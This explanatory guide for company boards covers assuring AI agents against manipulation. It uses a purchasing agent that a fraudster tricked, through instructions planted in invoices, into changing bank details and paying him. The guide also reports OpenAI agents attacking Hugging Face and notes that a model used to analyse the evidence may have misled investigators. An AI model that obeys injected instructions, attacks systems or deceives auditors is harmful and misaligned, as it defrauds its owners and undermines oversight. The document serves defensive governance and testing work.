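Technical standards are meant to explain how to comply with the Act. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, supplies the technical detail, and a European companion, prEN 18229-1, connects that detail to the Act. The international standard reached its final-draft stage in spring 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*. The companion's contents may change, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft that went out for comment in May. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, still listed both standards as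 under development in July. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that follow a European standard written for the Act will be legally presumed to comply only once the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission will first review each standard and submit it for listing only if it reflects the Act accurately.

A supplier that cites ISO/IEC 24970 should therefore say which version it means and list what its product records. In VDE's summary of the December 2025 draft, most of the required log contents concern errors, such as error codes, failed operations and attempts to recover from them. When the purchasing agent paid the fraudster, every operation succeeded, so a log of errors would have been empty.

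## Independent checks, certificates and suppliers' claims

The supplier of the purchasing agent might show the board a report from an outside testing firm that found no way to manipulate the agent. The firm would have had little more independence than the supplier's own staff if the supplier chose the attacks, ran the agent on its own computers, made half the fee depend on a clean result and could have withheld an unfavourable report.

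### What independence requires

The customer can decide which harm independent testers should try to cause, such as a payment to an unapproved account, but the testers must be free to choose their attacks. If the supplier excludes scanned invoices from the test because few customers send them, a fraudster may find that scans are the easiest way to manipulate the system.

Testers also need access to the agent the company uses and to its records, including those of earlier failures. If they test only a demonstration copy, they cannot discover, for example, that someone in the finance department switched off a safeguard last month.

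Independent testers need the right to report failures to the people who rely on the result. Suppose a weak agent has a 30% chance of passing any one firm's test. A supplier that hires four firms and publishes only favourable reports has a 76% chance of getting at least one pass to publish (1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76), even if every firm is honest. The board should therefore ask for a list of all the tests the supplier commissioned, and should receive reports directly from the testers.

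Finally, the testing firm's fee must be the same whatever the result. The firm may still be lenient in the hope of another contract, so the board or its audit committee, not the manager whose project is being tested, should choose the firm.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the safeguards it examines. Her company sells AI assurance, so she stands to benefit if buyers become more demanding. But she suggests questions that buyers can ask for free: who carried out the assessment, what expertise they had, and which safeguards it covered or left out.

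### METR's examination of OpenAI's records

A recent investigation shows how hard these conditions are to meet, even when a developer cooperates. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at the company examining its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research (2026) also published, sets out their findings and the terms of their work.

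OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents' runs, including the agents' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the place where the agents had exchanged messages. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI supplied several times. They could not run the main model involved either, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run it at that point.

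For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 records of runs, which OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 records chosen by a simple search. To check whether anything important was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the run that had produced each one. They concluded that their records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many records had gaps, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of those agents' activity.

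An auditor could check the purchasing agent's log in the same way, by picking 100 payments from the bank statement and looking for each in the log. If 5% of all payments were missing from the log, she would have less than a 1% chance of finding all 100 (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006).

The investigators could answer most of their agreed questions, such as which models took part and in what order events happened. They could not rule out that other models had played a small part, or that some records were inaccurate. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though this OpenAI model had taken part in the incident. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Boards should ask auditors which AI tools they will use and who supplies them.

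OpenAI set the dates under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. They did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in had gone or whether the planned repairs would be effective, which is probably what a customer would most want to know. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation that included the causes of the behaviour could take weeks or months.

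OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the outside assessment would inform its own technical report. METR did not endorse that report, though a reader might easily assume it had. METR did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope.

METR took no fee, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR notes otherwise in the report. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its decisions during drafting and editing. That pressure would remain under any fee arrangement, because investigators with no legal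 right of access depend on being invited back.

### What each checker can see

For the purchasing agent, the board can draw on four groups, each of which has different access and different reasons to miss a problem:

| Checker | What it can see | What it may not see | Why it might overlook a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The product's design, and attacks on its other customers | The company's permissions, supplier list and approval routine | Bad results could cost it sales |
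| Company's security team | The agent in daily use, its logs and the software connected to it | How the developer trained the model, and failures the supplier has not disclosed | It may have approved the design, or its managers may want to launch on time |
| Internal audit | Contracts, approvals, incident reports and whether staff follow the rules | Technical weaknesses that only a skilled attacker would find | Its staff may have advised on the controls, or may not want to embarrass senior colleagues |
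| Outside testers | Whatever the contract lets them see, and methods that worked on other clients | Anything outside the scope, and changes made after they leave | They may want more work from the same customer |

Internal auditors are employees who check a company's controls and normally report to a committee of the board. They can find out whether anyone acted on the last test report, though they are unlikely to invent a new prompt injection.

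The four groups can examine different aspects of the same safeguard. The supplier can show how its product enforces the £10,000 payment limit. The security team can confirm that the limit is switched on, internal audit can check who has changed it, and outside testers can try to get round it. But if all four rely on the supplier's test report, the board has only one piece of evidence.

A company that cannot afford a long outside test could have its own team do most of the testing and pay an outsider to check a sample. Suppose the team recorded the wrong result for 10% of its 300 hostile invoices. An outsider who compared 30 randomly chosen results with the logs and the test bank statement would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). The outsider should also write some new attacks, because checking the sample would not reveal whether the team had overlooked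 a whole type of attack.

### Why a model's result does not transfer

A supplier's best evidence may be about the language model rather than the purchasing agent. Suppose the supplier reports that attacks on the model succeed 0.2% of the time on average across 28 scenarios, each with the same number of attacks. The successes could all come from one scenario, which would make its rate 28 × 0.2% = 5.6%. If that scenario involves changing payment details, 5.6% is a better, though still rough, guide to the company's risk than 0.2%.

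The company's instructions could raise the rate further. The company has told its agent to keep supplier records up to date, so a request to correct an account number looks like part of the job. The same request might have looked out of place in the AI supplier's test, giving the model more reason to refuse it.

Tools and permissions also matter. If the model in the supplier's test could only read and send email, the test did not show whether it would misuse a tool for editing bank details. Even if attacks succeed no more often than in the supplier's test, broader permissions may make each success more damaging. The supplier may also have tested the model with a filter that the company has not bought or has switched off.

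The model's result still helps a company choose between models, and a bad result is a strong warning. If attackers regularly manipulate a model in simple tests, the company has little reason to expect a few sentences of its own instructions to stop them. Results for ordinary software, such as the payment limit, transfer more easily, because a customer with the same version and settings can check them with a few requests.

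### What to demand in the contract

A buyer has most influence before it signs. For the purchasing agent, it could ask for:

- twenty working days' notice of any change to the model, the supplier's instructions or the tools, and the right to keep the old version until the company has tested the new one;
- same-day notice of urgent security repairs, which the supplier may install immediately;
- the full record of the supplier's tests on the current version, including failed and unpublished ones;
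- permission for the company and its testers to attack a copy with the same settings, and to share the results with the board, auditors and regulators;
- logs that the company can copy to its own storage, and access to old model versions for investigations;
- notice within 24 hours if somebody manipulates the same product at another customer;
- the names of other firms whose models or tools the product depends on, with a promise that they will also give notice of changes;
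- the right to leave without penalty if the supplier breaks these terms or fails to repair a serious weakness by an agreed date.

The company's last adversarial test took five working days, so twenty days would give it time to book testers, repair what they find and test again. The company cannot delay an urgent repair that long, but it could lower the agent's limit from £10,000 to £500 per invoice until it has retested.

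A small company may have to accept a large developer's standard terms. It might get better terms from the firm that built the agent on the developer's model, since that firm can test updates before passing them on. The company can also check for unannounced changes by sending the same 200 invoices to a test copy of the agent every night. If the agent normally refers about 30 of them to a clerk and one night refers 60, something has almost certainly changed. An unchanged number would be weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because an update can alter how the agent handles new attacks without affecting these invoices.

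Some buyers might ask the supplier to guarantee that nobody can manipulate the agent. A supplier that signs this guarantee has accepted some liability but has not shown that the agent is secure. The contract should state what the supplier will pay, and up to what limit, if somebody manipulates the agent.

### What the main certificates cover

Suppliers often answer questions about security with a certificate. The best-known standards and schemes for AI cover quite different things:

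| Standard or scheme | What it covers | Evidence of resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | None directly |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security requirements for AI models and systems | Indirect |
| AIUC-1 | Particular AI agents, with repeated tests | Some, for the agents and attacks tested |

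To obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an organisation must satisfy an auditor that it assesses the risks of its AI, assigns responsibility for them, reviews its own work and corrects failures. These are good practices, but the standard sets no maximum attack success rate. A supplier could hold the certificate even though its agent paid one hostile invoice in ten, if it had assessed that risk and accepted it under its own rules. The certificate may also cover only some of the supplier's products. A buyer should ask for its scope and for the statement of applicability, in which the supplier lists the controls it uses and explains why it left out others.

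ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, including the competence of their auditors. It helps a buyer judge the issuer of a certificate, but the auditors still examine a management system.

The standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation, deals more directly with manipulation. It classes data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as threats particular to AI, and calls for testing before release. It does not set a pass mark for these tests either, and a supplier may simply declare that it meets the requirements. The buyer should ask who checked that the requirements were met, and request the test results.

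AIUC-1 comes closest to what the board wants. The standard is published by the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* reports that AIUC describes the standard as grounded in testing and updates it every quarter. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements for outside parties to test at least every three months for harmful, out-of-scope and other high-risk outputs. Some of these tests concern bias or angry replies, so an agent could do well on them and still pay a fraudster. The board should ask for the latest test report and check whether the testers tried to get the agent to make a fraudulent payment.

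The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says each assessment begins with choosing which agents to cover, usually the riskiest. A certificate for the supplier's customer service agent is therefore no evidence that its purchasing agent is safe. AIUC's staff then look for gaps and help the client close them. This may well make the agent safer, but it raises Desai's concern about people examining safeguards they helped to create. Other organisations do part of the work. For example, BSI, the British standards body, audits the client's policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

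Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, expects AIUC-1 to take several cycles to settle, as earlier certifications did, while auditors compete and buyers learn what to ask. Until then, buyers should be especially careful to read the testers' own report and not rely on the certificate alone.

Desai reports that AIUC and AICPA, the American accountants' body, now offer AIUC-1 together with SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls. The combination would give the board evidence about both the organisation and the agent, provided each covers the product the board is buying.

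### New rules for AI developers

Governments have also begun to address independent checks, but mainly for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In July 2026, law firms reported that Illinois had become the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The main requirements of the law, SB 315, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to Cooley (2026). These developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later.

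The law includes several of the conditions for independence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report, and adds that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. According to Wilson Sonsini, developers must also give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish.

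Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes a requirement to audit compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a broader audit of the developer's obligations under the law and its internal controls. On either reading, the auditor would not test whether the purchasing agent pays forged invoices, and the law does not require the agent's owner to commission an audit.

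California has concentrated on rules for auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which establishes how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an early version of the bill as setting minimum standards for audits carried out under state laws. A version from March 2026 required auditors to enrol, banned conflicts of interest and provided for reports of misconduct, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. An ordinary company might use the register to find an auditor, but the register does not oblige it to have its AI checked.

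On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls over the developers' models, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

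It also leaves much of the auditor's role undecided. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories have not agreed on a common auditor or testing method. Desai points out that they also have not defined who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for their board committees to first meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

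In *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, IANS quotes the signatories as saying the measures will give customers "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". But the auditors will report to committees of the developers' own boards. A customer that wants to see the auditors' findings should ask for them in its contract.

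## What directors must ask for, and how the evidence fits together

Courts and regulators in Delaware, Britain and Australia expect directors to inform themselves and to act on what they learn, though some are stricter than others. Directors do not have to guarantee that nobody can manipulate the company's AI.

### What the law expects

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts decide when directors are personally liable for harm they failed to prevent. *Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that important information about the company's compliance reaches them. Later decisions established that directors can be liable if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore it. Both involve bad faith, so a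 director who tried and made a mistake is usually not liable under this kind of claim.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. They alleged that the board had no food-safety committee and no regular way of hearing about food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. Few companies depend on an AI agent that pays invoices as much as Blue Bell depended on food safety, but a bank might depend that much on an AI system that moves its customers' money.

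Shareholders of the software company SolarWinds had less success in 2022. Hackers had hidden malicious code in an update that thousands of customers installed. The board had left cybersecurity to two committees, which allegedly told it very little. The judge criticized the board's oversight but dismissed the case because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. He also noted that they had not alleged the company broke the law. When a company's AI agent pays a fraudster, the company has usually lost money without breaking any law, so its shareholders might face the same difficulty.

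Delaware therefore requires a good-faith effort, which is less than a guarantee and less than most people would call a careful process. None of the three cases involved AI, so lawyers can only infer how a court would treat a board after someone manipulated its AI. A board that aimed only to avoid liability would need very little of the evidence needed for a sensible decision.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, and on outside experts. The company must have chosen an outside expert with reasonable care, and the director must reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. If testers examined only the purchasing agent's network, a director could reasonably rely on them about the network but not about prompt injection.

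According to a guide in the National Law Review, an unverified answer from a consumer chatbot should not count as expert input of this kind. In the guide's hypothetical case, a director asks a chatbot about a proposed acquisition and quotes its reassuring but faulty conclusion to the board without saying where it came from. A director who asked a chatbot to summarise the purchasing agent's test log would run a further risk, because one of the hundreds of hostile invoices in the log might manipulate the summary.

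Britain's Corporate Governance Code applies to many listed companies, which must comply with its provisions or explain why they have not. Provision 29 requires the board to review the company's risk management and internal controls at least once a year, and to declare whether the material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which publishes the Code, asks for less than a guarantee. According to its *Provision 29 Mythbuster*, a clearly signposted declaration is enough if the board demonstrates oversight of the controls and confidence in them. The board need not commission outside assurance.

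The declaration also describes a single day, so if the purchasing agent had a serious weakness from March to November and the company fixed it before its year ended in December, the board would not have to report it unless the failure had become public. The FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026) explains that the company's auditor reads the declaration and considers whether it conflicts with the accounts or with anything learned during the audit, but gives no opinion on it and need not test the controls.

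Each board decides which controls are material, according to the FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024). Most companies seem to have identified 30 to 50. Grant Thornton reports that the FRC's examples include controls over fraud, cyber risk and new technologies. A £30,000 daily limit on one agent may be too small to matter to a large company's shareholders, but the company might run 200 agents on one model, and a single attack might work on all of them. Companies will make the first declarations in 2027, so no court has yet considered one.

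Australia's financial regulator, APRA, goes further. Its binding standard on information security, CPS 234, makes the board of a bank, insurer or pension fund ultimately responsible for security proportionate to the threats. In its letter of April 2026, APRA added that boards should understand AI well enough to challenge management, and should set triggers for action when an AI system does not operate as expected. The letter lists prompt injection and the manipulation of autonomous agents among the common routes of attack, and reports gaps in what companies' security tests cover. Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, describe the letter's expectations for boards as the first specific to AI that the regulator has published.

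APRA expects proportionate risk management, not perfect security. Its letter creates no new binding requirements and cites no court ruling on a manipulated system, but APRA threatens enforcement against companies that manage AI risks badly. Lawyers at the Australian firm MinterEllison think that directors' general duty of care clearly applies to AI agents, and that companies will generally be liable for what their agents do, even without a human instruction. Evans, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI agents from the boardroom*, cite no decision testing either point.

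### Attacks with AI and attacks on the company's AI

On 5 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published guidance for boards with the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD). It proposes four main questions for management:

- How vulnerable is the organisation to AI-enabled attacks?
- Where could minor weaknesses combine into a major incident?
- Does the organisation have control of its cybersecurity fundamentals?
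- Could it keep operating during a serious incident?

These questions concern criminals who use AI to break into the company. The guidance warns that advanced models can find and exploit software flaws in hours instead of days, and can help people who previously lacked the skill to do so. It covers the company's own AI only briefly: AI agents should have only the access their duties require, and any AI used for cyber defence should be secure and supervised by people.

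Even if the purchasing agent's owner can answer all four questions well, installs security updates promptly and has rehearsed the recovery plan, the agent might still obey the instructions in the fraudster's invoice.

The August guidance is not at fault for this, because it deals with a different and urgent threat. The Australian Signals Directorate had already covered the manipulation of agents in May, in joint guidance with five other agencies, but wrote that document mainly for the people who build and run agents. A director who reads only the August guidance could easily believe she has covered AI risk. The two threats are connected, since a fraudster can use AI to write 500 different hostile invoices in an afternoon.

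*Discussion Guide for Board Decisions on AI* (Touhill, 2026), in the handbook of the National Association of Corporate Directors and the Internet Security Alliance, suggests that American directors ask whether the company can detect an AI-enabled attack, whether its own AI systems are "hardened" against prompt injection, data poisoning and jailbreaks, and how it tests, certifies and monitors those systems. The question about testing, certification and monitoring matters more than the one about hardening, which management can answer with a yes.

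Guidance about agents can also leave out manipulation. Evans and colleagues recommend that boards agree on "bright lines", things an agent must never do by itself, such as making irreversible payments above a set amount. They also want every agent classified by its function, predictability, surroundings, access and autonomy, and reclassified when any of these changes materially. This advice is useful, but their list of new risks omits outsiders who deliberately steer an agent. It covers only agents that misread their goals, drift, interfere with each other or misuse their tools. Bright lines would still limit what an outsider could gain, provided ordinary software enforces them.

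### What an assurance case adds

By now the purchasing agent's owner has a penetration test report, an adversarial test record, logs and a supplier's certificate. The owner can combine these in an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim about a system to its evidence, assumptions and known gaps. It divides one main claim into smaller ones until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support. This makes it easier to see which claims have no evidence than it would be in a folder of favourable reports.

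Engineers developed these arguments for systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants because they could not test such systems for long enough. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a rule of thumb. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. A failure that would prevent an airliner from landing safely must happen less than once in about a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

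By the same rule, after 300 failed attacks on the purchasing agent, there is about a 50% chance that the next 300 comparable attacks will all fail.

Aircraft engineers close the gap by studying the design. If they have good reason to be 95% confident that it contains no relevant faults, the same n hours of clean testing justify predicting about 10n more clean hours. They can then put the system into service and use each year of safe operation as evidence for the next. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for current AI, because its behaviour comes from training on examples and nobody can inspect it as they would a design. Past safe operation is also a poor guide if software updates or new attacks make next year different from last year.

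They therefore recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and guarding it with simpler systems that engineers do understand. They accept that many systems also need the AI itself to be made trustworthy to some degree. For example, a self-driving car's guard may need AI to recognise a pedestrian. The purchasing agent is easier to guard, because ordinary software can compare two account numbers. A system that gives medical advice is much harder, because no simple program can recognise every piece of bad advice.

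### The purchasing agent's file

After losing £12,600 to a fraudster in August, the company builds release 3.5 of its agent. The agent can no longer edit supplier records, and it answers emails by choosing one of three standard replies. It can look up orders but has no access to contracts. The payment software pays only accounts on the supplier list. Three employees can edit that list but must first phone the supplier on a number the company already has. Every Friday, a finance manager compares the week's payments with orders and deliveries, without using the agent's records.

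Management asks the board to let the agent pay invoices of up to £10,000, within the existing limit of £30,000 a day. A clerk will handle larger invoices from the original documents, without a note from the agent. This is the file that management presents:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | Someone who controls everything the agent reads cannot make it pay an account that no employee has approved, or disclose suppliers' bank details or prices. Through other false payments, he cannot cost the company more than £150,000 before somebody notices |
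| Unsafe decisions | Paying an unapproved account; paying an approved supplier for goods the company did not order or receive; disclosing suppliers' bank details or prices |
| Attacker | Any outsider, including a supplier on the list, with unlimited time and messages. The claim excludes employees who can edit the supplier list or the payment software, and anyone who has stolen their logins |
| Assumptions | The agent has no other way to pay; suppliers' phone numbers on record are genuine; order and delivery records are accurate |
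| Strongest counter-evidence | Release 3.4 had an instruction to refer changes of bank details to a clerk, and a fraudster still got it to change an account number. Release 3.3 paid 9 of 120 hostile test invoices |
| Residual risk | A dishonest supplier on the list could obtain up to £150,000. A fooled agent could also leave genuine invoices unpaid until a supplier stops delivering |
| Owner | The finance director, who can switch the agent off without asking anyone |
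| Expiry | 31 March, or sooner if anyone changes the model, instructions, tools, permissions or limits, or if the agent makes a false payment |

The £150,000 is five working days at £30,000 a day, the most the agent could pay out between one Friday's comparison and the next. A second table gives the evidence for each step between a hostile invoice and a loss:

| Step | What must be true | Evidence | Weak point |
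|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the invoice | Nothing: the case assumes that the invoice is hostile | None needed | None |
| The model responds | Nothing: the case assumes that the model obeys the invoice | None needed; the 300 failed attacks on release 3.4 are background | None |
| The agent calls a tool | Its login cannot edit the supplier list, open contracts or send free text | An outside tester sent 40 forbidden commands with the agent's login, and the software refused them all | A later update might restore a permission |
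| The software pays | It refuses unlisted accounts and any payment over the limits | The tester made 60 requests just outside the rules, some from three copies of the agent at once, and the software refused them all | An administrator could change the rules |
| Staff maintain the supplier list | Only three people can edit it, and they phone first | Penetration testers could not get into the list; internal audit compared the last 50 changes with phone records | One of the 50 changes had no matching call |
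| The finance manager compares records | She finds false payments by Friday | She found all 20 that internal audit had planted | With only 20 planted, she might still miss up to 14% |

The case does not depend on how the language model behaves, so it needs no limit on the number of messages an attacker may send. The company's earlier claim, about an outsider with 200 messages a month, needed about 60,000 clean tests. Here the tester needed 100 direct requests, because ordinary software gives the same answer every time. The model's resistance is still useful as an extra barrier not counted in the file.

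The Friday comparison is the least certain part. To take £150,000 in a week, a supplier would need at least 15 false payments of up to £10,000 each, and the manager would have to miss all of them for the loss to continue into a second week. She is unlikely to do so if she misses payments at random, but much more likely to if the supplier has also forged the delivery notes, because the forged notes would make every false payment look genuine.

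The claim depends on all four of the steps that need evidence, so it can be weaker than any one of them. If a director is 95% confident in each step, and the steps could fail independently, she can be only 81% confident that all four hold (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). The supplier list is the doubtful step, so more documents about the payment software would hardly help. She should ask why one change had no matching call, and whether the supplier has since confirmed that change.

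Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that somebody argue against an assurance case before anyone relies on it. The company could give an internal auditor a day to do this, and he might notice that the file covers changes to account numbers but not to phone numbers. A fraudster could write in January saying that a supplier's phone number has changed, then ask in March to change the supplier's bank account. An employee would phone the number on record, and the fraudster would answer. The company could fix this by calling the old number to confirm every change of phone number, and the file would need new evidence that employees do so.

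This attack works even though every part of the system follows its rules. Bloomfield and Rushby call such events system failures and say they often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. If the file had covered only the agent and its software, nobody would have thought about the phone.

### What to ask, and which answers should worry a director

Most directors will not read the test logs. They can ask questions that management cannot answer well without having done the work:

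| Question | Evidence that answers it | Answer that should worry a director | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions would we not accept? | A written list of harms, with amounts, that the board has approved | "It has to be secure" | Harms that nobody has thought of |
| How hard is it to fool the model? | A test record that includes attackers who adapt, with results for each scenario | "The success rate was 0%" | Attacks that nobody tried |
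| If someone fools it, what is the most it can do? | A list of its permissions, and forbidden requests made with its login | "Its instructions don't allow that" | Harm by routes the limits do not cover |
| Could an intruder change the limits? | A penetration test whose scope includes the payment software and the supplier list | "We are certified" | Flaws that nobody has published |
| Would the person who approves notice? | Her miss rate on false requests planted among real ones | "An experienced colleague checks everything" | How she would handle a new kind of fraud |
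| How soon would we find out? | The share of planted attacks that staff detected, and the longest delay | "We had no alarms all year" | Attacks unlike the planted ones |
| Has it happened already? | Payments compared with suppliers' own statements | "Nobody has reported anything" | Frauds that staff recorded as mistakes |
| Who checked, apart from the people who built it? | A report sent directly to the board, and a list of all the tests commissioned | "The supplier had it tested" | Whatever the scope left out |
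| What has changed since the test? | The tested version compared with the one in use today | "Nothing significant" | Updates that the supplier did not announce |
| Can we switch it off tonight? | A timed rehearsal by ordinary staff, including how they would pay suppliers the next day | "The supplier can do that for us" | Whether the right person would be awake |

Answers that cite certification, experienced staff or a lack of alarms are worrying because they offer something easier to obtain in place of the evidence the director asked for. The answers may all be true, and these things are better to have than to lack.

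The last question is whether people without specialised technical knowledge can stop an agent immediately, as Evans and colleagues recommend. They advise companies to test this like any other emergency procedure. APRA likewise expects a credible fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation.

A small company cannot produce all this, and AICD (2026) accepts that many smaller organisations will be unable to follow every step of its guidance. Such a company could remove the agent's editing permission, set a low daily limit with its bank and have the owner read the bank statement every Friday. These measures could be described on a single page and would support much the same claim.

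### Whether the file becomes paperwork

Nada Kakabadse and Andrew Kakabadse argue in Board Agenda that documents can prove that a board took a decision, but not that it understood the decision. In their example, directors approve a recruitment tool after the vendor assures them that it has been rigorously tested. Legal, compliance and procurement staff all do their jobs, but six months later the tool appears to be rejecting candidates from particular backgrounds, and nobody on the board can explain why it had seemed a good choice. The Kakabadses doubt that the organisations with the thickest compliance manuals will be the ones that succeed with AI.

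Safety engineers have seen assurance cases give false reassurance. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was already safe, treated the work as a formality, and missed the danger that destroyed it. The case was arguably worse than nothing, because it reassured people who might otherwise have looked for that danger.

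A company could produce the purchasing agent's file in the same spirit, by copying last year's version, changing the dates and writing "none identified" beside the counter-evidence. ASIC and APRA's *Resilience at frontier AI speed*, a summary of a meeting with Australian financial companies, reports that it is increasingly urgent to match awareness of the risk with evidence of implementation and practical testing. Without that evidence, the file would show only that the company is aware of the risk.

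The objection is a good reason to keep the file short and check it against what the system does, but not to do without one. Without a file, the same directors would decide based on a presentation. A director can pick one claim in the file and ask for a demonstration. If the file says that the payment software refuses an unlisted account, a tester can attempt such a payment in front of her in two minutes. She can also ask a colleague to explain, without notes, why the agent may pay invoices at all. Finally, she can ask what result would have led management to withdraw its request, because if no result would have, the file had no influence on the decision.

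The safer course is to record each weakness together with what the company did about it, even though shareholders or regulators may later read the record. In Delaware, directors can be liable for knowingly ignoring a warning. Some lawyers might still prefer a blander document.

### The board's choices

The file should lead to one of five decisions: approve the system, narrow its permissions, add human approval, run a trial or refuse.

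Whether to approve the agent depends on how much it is worth as well as how much it might lose. If it saves £80,000 a year and can lose at most £150,000 a year, it pays for itself on average as long as the yearly chance of that loss is below about 53% (80/150). If the company compared payments only once a month and could lose £600,000, the chance would have to be below about 13%. If the agent could empty an £8 million account, the chance would have to be below 1%, and the 300 failed attacks fall far short of showing that. This calculation leaves out smaller losses and harm to other people, and a company that could not survive losing £600,000 should not rely on averages. Still, if the maximum loss is small, a board can make a reasonable decision with only a rough idea of how often attacks succeed.

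Narrowing the permissions is usually the best response to weak evidence about the model, because ordinary software can enforce the change at once. The purchasing agent was almost as useful after it lost the ability to edit supplier records.

Human approval does not limit the size of the possible loss, so it is worth adding mainly where no software rule can separate a good decision from a bad one and the approver can consult evidence the agent did not prepare.

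A trial fits the six agencies' advice to start with little autonomy. It shows how the agent handles genuine invoices and how much work it creates for staff, but it is weak evidence about whether the agent can be manipulated unless the company plants attacks. The board should decide beforehand which results would end the trial. Otherwise the trial may become permanent because nobody remembers to stop it.

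A board is right to refuse a system if manipulation could make it cause harm that the company can neither limit nor reverse, such as advising a pregnant patient to take a dangerous drug with no doctor involved. Refusing does not have to mean giving up automation. The agencies advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. For example, if most suppliers would send invoices in a fixed electronic format, ordinary software could match them to orders without a language model.

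Once the company has closed the gap in its phone checks, the board could reasonably approve release 3.5 of the purchasing agent for invoices up to £10,000 until 31 March. Larger invoices would stay with the clerk. The approval should name the events that suspend it, such as a payment to an unlisted account or a missed Friday comparison, so that the finance director can switch the agent off that day without waiting for the next board meeting.
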